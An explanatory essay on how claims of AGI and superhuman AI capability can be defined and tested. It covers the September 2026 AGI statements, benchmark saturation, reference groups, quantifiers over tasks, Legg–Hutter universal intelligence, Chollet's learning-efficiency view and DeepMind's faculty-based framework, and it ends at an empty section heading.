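# How to define and test general superhuman capability in AI

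## What a claim of general superhuman ability asserts

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs better than a stated group of people on that task under stated conditions. Pocket calculators have long met this standard for arithmetic, and chess programs have long beaten the best players. A system has general superhuman capability if it outperforms people across virtually all tasks in some broad, stated range, such as everything that office workers do at a computer. Researchers have not agreed on how to define that threshold or test for it. In September 2026 two prominent executives announced that AI had crossed a related threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks.

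### The September 2026 statements

On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Duprey 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*). In the post, Huang gives the number of Nvidia chips that trained Astra and a short timeline of OpenAI's products, and mentions the chips still to come, but he does not explain what would count as AGI.

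The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. However, The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman used one of OpenAI's own definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". His recorded remarks are looser. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it.

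Huang had been more specific earlier in the year. In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he did not mention this test in September. On an earnings call on 26 August he said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", according to Duprey. Eleven days later he left out the words "for many tasks". Critics pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips and has a large stake in OpenAI. That is a motive to overclaim, but it does not make the claim false, and nobody can show that the claim is false without knowing what Huang means by AGI.

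The Next Web noted that OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Scores that high lead to saturation, where the leading systems all score close to the maximum and researchers can no longer use the benchmark to compare them.

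A percentage also doesn't show how a system compares with people. That requires a human baseline, which is a record of how a sample of people did on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, has a human baseline, and Astra compared very well with it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, still said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Five things to settle first

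Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, answered the phrase "generally smarter than humans" with a string of questions, which Information Age printed. Which humans? Smarter at what? In which environments and conditions, and with what tools and memory? To these one has to add how much better and how dependably, and who or what decides that an answer is right. A complete claim then looks like this:

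> System *S*, with resources *R*, outperforms reference group *H* by margin *m*, with reliability *r*, on [average / most / every one] of the tasks in range *T*, where *K* determines which answers are correct.

A claim of general superhuman ability has a quantifier and five parts: the tasks, the people, the system with its resources, the margin with its reliability, and the source of correct answers. If the claim leaves any of these unspecified, two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it is true.

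One part of the claim is the range of tasks it covers. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, so the range contains a value judgement. The range would also change if the labour market changed, even if no AI system did. Much paid work is physical, so the charter's wording, read literally, includes jobs such as plumbing, which a claim about "cognitive" tasks would exclude.

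Speakers that month used different reference groups, meaning the people the system has to beat. Roytburg cites a definition built on the "well-educated adult". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, compared Astra with himself and found that it did only things he could do, but faster.

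The group can also change without anyone announcing it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks that Roytburg presents as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete. One is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reasonably objects that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence.

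The claim also needs to specify the system being tested, including the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly with the harness. Time is another resource to specify. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task and 65.7% for its predecessor at roughly 75, according to Franzen. Comparing these results with a person's would mean little unless the person also had a time limit.

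People can also easily credit one model with another's work. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly warns against counting the work of several systems as the ability of one.

A claim of superhuman ability also involves a margin over humans and how often the system achieves it. The economist Basil Halperin asked an OpenAI model to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did so, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. That is a success if the claim was that the system can do the task, but not if the claim was that it can do the task unsupervised. The model was GPT-5.6, so the episode is weak evidence about Astra either way. The claim also needs to specify what the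 margin measures, such as speed or quality. Brockman said that Astra often works through spreadsheets and web pages "at superhuman speed". Goertzel's complaint that it is merely faster is consistent with that, because a system can be superhuman in speed and ordinary in quality.

A test of general superhuman ability also needs a way to decide which answers are correct. The rules of chess settle who won. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key, and a computer can check every step of some proofs. A screenplay needs judges, who may disagree. In Huang's March test, the market is the judge, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that it is "a hypothetical" until someone builds the billion-dollar business with a model. Judging becomes harder as the claimed ability increases, because a system far enough ahead of people will produce answers that no person can easily grade.

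### On average, on most tasks, on every task

Even when all five parts are settled, the claim can mean at least three things. Here *s(t)* is the system's score on task *t*, *h(t)* is the human baseline on the same task, and *d(t)* = *s(t)* − *h(t)* is the system's lead.

- On average: the mean of *d(t)* over all tasks in *T* is greater than *m*.
- On most tasks: *d(t)* is greater than *m* for more than half of the tasks in *T*.
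- On every task: *d(t)* is greater than *m* for each task in *T*, including the worst.

A hypothetical system tested on five tasks is enough to show how these differ. Scores are the percentage of items correct, and for now any lead counts, so *m* = 0.

| Task | Human baseline | System | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| Finding faults in a program | 60 | 85 | +25 |
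| Translating a letter | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Planning a delivery round | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| Reading a clock in a photograph | 95 | 20 | −75 |
| Mean | 72 | 69.4 | −2.6 |

The system does better than people on most of the tasks (three of the five), but not on all of them, and its average score is 2.6 points lower than theirs.

If the system's makers improve its clock-reading score from 20 to 60, still far below the human 95, its mean rises to 77.4 and it becomes superhuman on average, although it still leads on the same three tasks. If the test then requires a lead of more than 5 points, on the grounds that 2 points in translation could be noise, the system still passes on the average, with a lead of 5.4, but fails on "most" because only its leads in mathematics and fault-finding are large enough. The average and the majority can therefore disagree in either direction, and only the strictest reading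 guarantees that the other two hold.

Another weakness of counting by majority is that the result depends on how someone defines one task. If the last row of the table were split into clocks, pressure gauges and kitchen scales, with the same scores on each, the same system would lead on only three of seven tasks and lose its majority.

These readings also differ in what can refute them. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old would be enough to refute a claim about every task. It is almost no evidence against a claim about most tasks, so a defender of OpenAI's charter wording could accept the example and keep the claim. No finite set of tests can prove a claim about every task in an open-ended range, because there is always an untried task. That may be why careful writers say "virtually all", which allows exceptions without specifying how many. Marcus and Brundage, however, set a threshold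 of eight of their ten tasks, which they would take as strong evidence of generality.

Small changes in wording can move a claim from one reading to another. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives OpenAI's earlier definition of AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as people or better. The charter's words are "most" and "outperform". The paraphrase covers more work but sets a lower bar for it, since matching people is enough. A system that tied with people on everything would satisfy the paraphrase but not the charter. The invented system above would satisfy the charter but not the paraphrase if its five tasks were all the work there was and any lead counted as outperforming.

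All three readings would agree if AI systems led or trailed people by the same amount on every task. A capability profile is a set of scores, one for each ability. It is jagged when the system is far above people on some tasks and below them on others, as in the table. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the profiles of real systems may well be jagged compared with people, and that progress may be uneven in the same way.

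### Narrow systems, AGI and ASI

Most of these problems did not arise for older superhuman systems, because each performed a single task. AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. When there is only one task, "on average", "on most" and "on every" mean the same thing. Success is also clearly defined, since the rules of Go determine who won and laboratory measurements show whether a predicted structure is right. Genewein and colleagues call both systems superhuman but do not count them as superintelligence, because each is superhuman in only a single domain.

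Breadth and level are separate dimensions, and a system can score high on either alone. The calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were general but, in Musser's phrase, "barely articulate". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with those models, since people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire Internet first. His objection is about how efficiently a system learns, which a table of the trained system's scores does not measure.

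Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system high on both dimensions, performing well above people across virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI above what large groups of human experts can achieve together on virtually all tasks of human interest. A theoretical measure, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, underlies both definitions. Their definitions therefore use all three kinds of quantifier: "most", "virtually all" (in place of "every") and an average. They also give the best argument for not insisting on exact thresholds, which is that if intelligence is a continuum and ASI lies far above AGI, rough markers are enough for discussing how AI might get from one to the other. That seems right for discussing pathways, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular model has passed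 the AGI marker.

Under the DeepMind definition, an AI qualifies as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, so saying that AGI has arrived does not imply that AI has surpassed people in general. OpenAI's charter definition requires AI to surpass people in most paid work. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now use the term AGI mean what he would call ASI.

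## Proposed definitions of the threshold

Researchers disagree about what to measure when defining the threshold. Most look at what a system can already do, and some look at how quickly it learns something new. The range of tasks also varies, from everything a computer could simulate down to the work employers pay for.

### Universal intelligence

The theoretical measure behind Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts, and the environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, the agent guesses how many will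 land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. Almost any game, challenge or test fits this pattern. The formal definition adds up how well the agent does across all of them:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
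- *E* is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
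- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot give them all the same weight. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4 and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong in an intelligence test. Weighting environments by simplicity likewise rewards agents that prefer the simpler explanation.

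Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earned a fifth of the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the 10-bit one would score about 0.031, or 32 times as much. Similarly, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed, because Deep Blue played one complex game superbly but could do nothing else.

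Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you must rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". Estimates can approach the true value, but building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

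The score is also an average, so success in one environment makes up for failure in another. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score, earns the most reward on average but not in each individual environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game that shows why. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player keeps the note by answering yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Even an agent with the highest possible score could therefore fail a test that required it to beat every person at every task.

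Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. Some fall-off is unavoidable, because if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, only finitely many can have a weight above any given level, so sufficiently complex environments must count for very little. But the objection to these particular weights is fair, since this argument does not explain why the weight should halve with each additional bit of complexity.

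The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable choices. However, *K* is an exponent, so a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice.

Decision theory, the framework Dominitz and Manski prefer, has one comparison that needs no weights, called dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. If an AI system dominated people, it could be ranked above them without averaging across states. When neither dominates, the ranking depends on the weight given to each state. A threshold on the Legg–Hutter scale would also need a human score, which nobody can compute either.

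### Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI framework, proposed by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position*, compares systems directly with people and rates them on performance and generality. A narrow system does one task or a clearly scoped set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper and date from September 2023.

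| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (human workers) |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
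| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. AlphaGo is at level 4 in this scheme, although Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in another paper Legg worked on.

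A system earns a rating by reaching that level on *most* tasks. The top level, ASI, requires outperforming every human, so on a literal reading an ASI could do so at 51% of cognitive tasks and be poor at the other 49%. The rule can also produce odd rankings. A system that outperformed everyone at 49% of tasks and was no better than an unskilled person at the rest would rate as Emerging. A system that matched the median skilled adult at everything would rate as Competent, one level higher, despite excelling at nothing. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model, which would show the difference between these two systems.

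The ratings are approximate because, according to the paper, unambiguous ones would require a standardized set of tasks. The table also has no grade between narrow and general, so a system that is competent in half of all fields has no obvious place in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into several levels. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since added a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

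### Outperforming large groups of experts

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" is a much stricter requirement than "most", but the definition does not quantify "greatly" and leaves open whether the system must outperform one gifted person or many people working together.

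Genewein and colleagues fill both gaps. They define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. The system must also finish in a tenth of the time or less. For example, it would have to do better within one year than 20,000 experts do in ten years, which is 200,000 person-years of work.

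The definition includes a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task, and no system could pass a test that allowed this. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build an ASI. History supports them, since the entire field of AI did not come close between 2010 and 2020, even with chips that improved every year.

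This definition cannot be tested directly, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010. The closest substitute is a problem that a field has already worked on for more than ten years. One such problem is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, which computer scientists had relied on for two decades. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation by one of its own models. These refutations are good evidence about one problem, but complexity theorists never worked on it as a single coordinated team of thousands, and the definition requires similar superiority in virtually all domains.

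Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative called "human obsolescence". A system would count as ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. They think this sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people may be able to use AI to improve their own performance far beyond the point where AI first overtakes them. They keep the 2010 version partly because the alternative could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no cognitive work, the system would still need them to direct it towards results that they find worthwhile.

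The alternative has a practical advantage that they do not mention: researchers could run the comparison with real people and current tools. The tasks would have to be hard, because a system that scores 100% alone will also score 100% with helpers, and the tie would not show whether people have become redundant.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues like that this definition concerns performance regardless of mechanism, and that economic value offers a possible yardstick. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also object that a system generates economic value only once somebody deploys it, so laws or social resistance could keep a fully capable system below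 the threshold. They would rather ask whether the system *could* do the work.

They also equate the charter's threshold with level 4, the 99th percentile. That is an interpretation, since the charter does not specify which humans the system has to outperform. The charter also does not specify how to measure "most" work. Suppose that low-paid jobs account for 60% of working hours but 40% of pay. A system that outperformed people only in the better-paid jobs would cover 60% of work measured by pay but 40% measured by hours, so it would meet the threshold only if work were measured by pay.

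Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed a narrower economic test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. This resembles Jensen Huang's test of whether an AI can create a billion-dollar company. Morris and colleagues approve of testing long, realistic tasks, but warn that making profit the only goal could encourage harmful behaviour.

### Speed of learning

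François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks that measuring skill is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of it or by training on unlimited data, so an impressive result may not show any ability to deal with something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and both reach 90% in an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, Chollet's measure would rate the first far higher despite their equal final scores.

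A fair comparison with people requires a test in which nobody benefits from special knowledge. Chollet proposes tasks that assume only what developmental psychologists think people are born with: basic notions of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. He excludes language and learned symbols such as arrows.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a definition so closely tied to one type of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Legg and Hutter had already discussed whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do many more things now.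 A claim that an AI outperforms people at their work is about what the AI can do now, like the adult's advantage, so it can be true even if the system needed an enormous amount of training.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. Unlike Chollet, they see no need to keep human performance as the main reference point, since systems that improve through self-play or simulation can surpass it without imitating anyone.

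The paper proposing SAI says that a good definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and it rejects most existing definitions on those grounds. However, it is not clear that SAI can be assessed. The paper explicitly leaves undefined which tasks have utility. It also gives no minimum speed, so a system that needed fifty years to learn each job would qualify as long as it eventually surpassed people. Measuring speed still requires choosing tasks, because a system may learn languages quickly and surgery slowly. Summarizing its speed means averaging across tasks or using the slowest, which is the same choice that arises with scores. SAI could also turn out to be a collection of specialists, since the paper expresses doubt that one system should handle both protein folding and laundry. Anyone making a claim about SAI would then have to say whether the collection counts as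 one system.

### The No Free Lunch dispute

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general", partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Similar results hold for methods that learn from data.

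For example, suppose a predictor sees the first three symbols of a four-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the fourth. Each three-symbol opening occurs in exactly two of the sixteen possible sequences, once followed by 0 and once by 1. Any rule the predictor follows will therefore be right in exactly eight cases, so no rule is better than any other.

Now suppose the world produces only the sequences 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010. The rule "repeat the symbol from two places back" is always right, and "guess the opposite of that symbol" is always wrong. The theorem still holds for the full set of sixteen, but it no longer helps in choosing a rule.

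Chollet's reply is essentially that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over all possible problems, and the problems that arise in a universe with particular laws of physics do not follow one. The Legg–Hutter measure avoids the theorem in another way, by giving simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an agent with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. But an agent can concentrate on the tasks that count most, and in the Legg–Hutter sum a finite number of environments makes up nearly all of the weight.

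Chollet nevertheless agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is specialized. People navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. They can find a route close to the shortest between a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, none of which human bodies evolved for, but could not survive on Venus. General intelligence in this sense is broad within a certain scope, and Chollet thinks that anyone who wants to build or measure it has to choose the scope first.

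Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the main objection in a December 2025 reply to LeCun. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that human brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

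Both sides have a point, but the argument that people can solve only "a tiny sliver of all possible problems" is weak, because it counts every possible problem equally and most of them have no pattern that anyone could learn or would want to. The paper's chess example is stronger. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary computer program. Chess has patterns that people can learn and want to learn, so this is a real limitation. Hassabis could answer that Carlsen would play just as well as the program by working through its instructions with pencil and paper. That is true, but each move would take longer than a lifetime. Whether people count as general therefore depends on the time limit, which is one of the resources that a claim of generality has to specify.

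None of this prevents one system from being superhuman across all human work. The No Free Lunch theorem and its relatives are about methods of search and learning, so they apply to definitions based on learning too. SAI avoids the problem because it covers only human tasks and useful ones. Definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject can be limited in the same way, including *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more plausibly, that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. But a superhuman system has to beat people, and it can do that even if AlphaFold is better at predicting protein structures.

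### Does generality depend on the mix of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further than Chollet and argues that generality exists only relative to a distribution of tasks. Majumdar writes the claim as AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*), where *A* is the agent, *T* a family of tasks, μ the probability of each task coming up, Π the scoring method and *B* the budget of computing power, time and other resources. The agent has to satisfy nine conditions, including transfer of learning between tasks and robustness to small changes. The most basic condition is breadth, which requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent scores at least θ on a task drawn at random from μ. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without a stated distribution is undefined, and that predicting a date for AGI is a category error.

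The invented system from the earlier five-task table shows what is right about this. With equal weights, it was 2.6 points behind people on average, mainly because it read clocks so badly. If clock reading makes up only 10% of the tasks and the other four share the rest equally, the same system is about 6.5 points ahead. It ties with people when clock reading makes up about 17% of the tasks.

The proof of Majumdar's central theorem compares two extreme tests, one made up of a single task that the agent does well and the other of a single task that it does badly. The agent passes the first and fails the second, but neither is a plausible test of generality. The proof does not show that the verdict would change between two reasonable descriptions of, say, office work.

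An agent that scores at least θ on every task in *T* satisfies the breadth condition under any distribution μ. One of Majumdar's own theorems implies this by showing that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average any distribution can produce equals the agent's score on its worst task. Requiring a worst-task score of at least θ therefore sets a threshold that does not depend on the distribution, although Majumdar takes the theorem to rule out such a threshold. Meeting it corresponds to the claim that a system is superhuman at every task. Majumdar grants that worst-case standards are well defined but rejects them because adding one adversarial task to *T* could ruin any agent's score. This standard does still depend on *T*, which is a good reason to choose *T* carefully.

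Majumdar also says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can overturn a claim of AGI. The proof adds a task that the agent fails and makes it a larger share of the distribution than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent currently fails on none, the added task has to make up more than 5% of the new distribution. If the agent already fails on 4.9%, a share of about 0.1% is enough. Small changes are therefore a real danger for systems near the limit, but not equally for all systems. The robustness theorem has a related flaw, because its last step works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

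Majumdar's final result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. Even if this holds, researchers can still test one particular system and state how likely they are to be wrong.

The paper allows claims about an explicitly limited class of distributions instead of a single one, which is a sensible compromise. For example, one could claim that the five-task system outperforms people on average in any job where reading clocks makes up less than 17% of the work and the other four tasks share the rest equally.

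## Which people the system is compared with

Most companies' definitions of AGI don't specify which people the system is compared with. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each refer to the best person at a task, a random person or the average of all humanity. The same score can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose 5% of people can read German and score 80 on a translation test, while everyone else scores 0. The average score is then 4, so a system that scores 2 would beat a random person 95% of the time but still be below average.

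The choice of comparison group matters most for skills that take years to learn. The invented scores below are for one task that requires such a skill and one that almost every adult can do.

| Who takes the test | Translating a German contract | Reading a clock in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 0 | 95 |
| Median adult with a secondary education | 5 | 96 |
| Median professional translator | 82 | 96 |
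| Best translator in the world | 97 | 96 |
| System | 85 | 20 |

At translation, the system is far ahead of adults in general and slightly ahead of the typical professional, but 12 points behind the best translator. It is behind every group at reading clocks. A company can therefore make its system look better at specialist work by choosing a weaker reference group, but this does not help with tasks that everyone finds easy.

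Comparing a system with professionals across a broad range of tasks means comparing it with a different person for each field, since few translators can also design a bridge. A system slightly worse than the specialist in every field would fail this comparison, even though no individual could do as much. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. Mollick concludes that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" meets this definition but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Google DeepMind's definition of ASI sets a much higher standard by comparing a system with groups of thousands of experts.

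### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which sets out a procedure for comparing a system with a stated population. The researchers began with ten cognitive faculties that psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science suggest are important for intelligent behaviour:

- Perception: extracting information from images, sound and text.
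- Generation: producing text, speech, movements and computer actions.
- Attention: focusing on particular information, thoughts or demands of a task.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking.
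- Problem solving: finding effective solutions in a particular domain.
- Social cognition: interpreting social situations and responding appropriately.

Problem solving and social cognition are composites, which draw on several of the other eight at once.

The procedure has three steps. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The test items should be held out, or kept private, so that no system has already seen the answers. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others should test the limits of human ability. The formats should also vary, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

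Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The researchers recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States), because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. This is a lower bar than the "well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI*, and far lower than the level of a professional in each field. A representative sample of 500 adults might include two doctors, so a system could outperform nearly the whole sample on medical questions and still be worse than a typical doctor.

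Third, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a capability profile made up of ten percentiles. The researchers describe three hypothetical examples:

1. The system scores below the sample median on one or more faculties. It has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real-world situations.
2. The system scores above the median on all ten. It matches at least half of the sample on each faculty and will probably do well in many real-world situations.
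3. The system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. It can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover.

The second profile is demanding because well under half of people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, the share would be one in 1,024, or (½)¹⁰. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A system with this profile would still be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

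Percentiles also don't show the size of a lead. If nearly everyone scores between 94 and 96 on a task, a system that scores 97 will be above the 99th percentile, but few users would notice the advantage.

Equal access to tools makes the comparison fairer but can defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches more than what it remembers. The DeepMind researchers would still test whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and customers will use the whole system. They ask that human participants at least get the same tools. Other differences are harder to remove. Language models take in text directly as symbols, while people have to see or touch it first, so the researchers suggest thinking of what the models do as an easier form of reading.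 They also want testers to measure speed, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Testers cannot yet carry out the whole procedure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* reports large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the paper, it also launched a contest on Kaggle, a data-science website, to build the evaluations.

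### The best person in a sample

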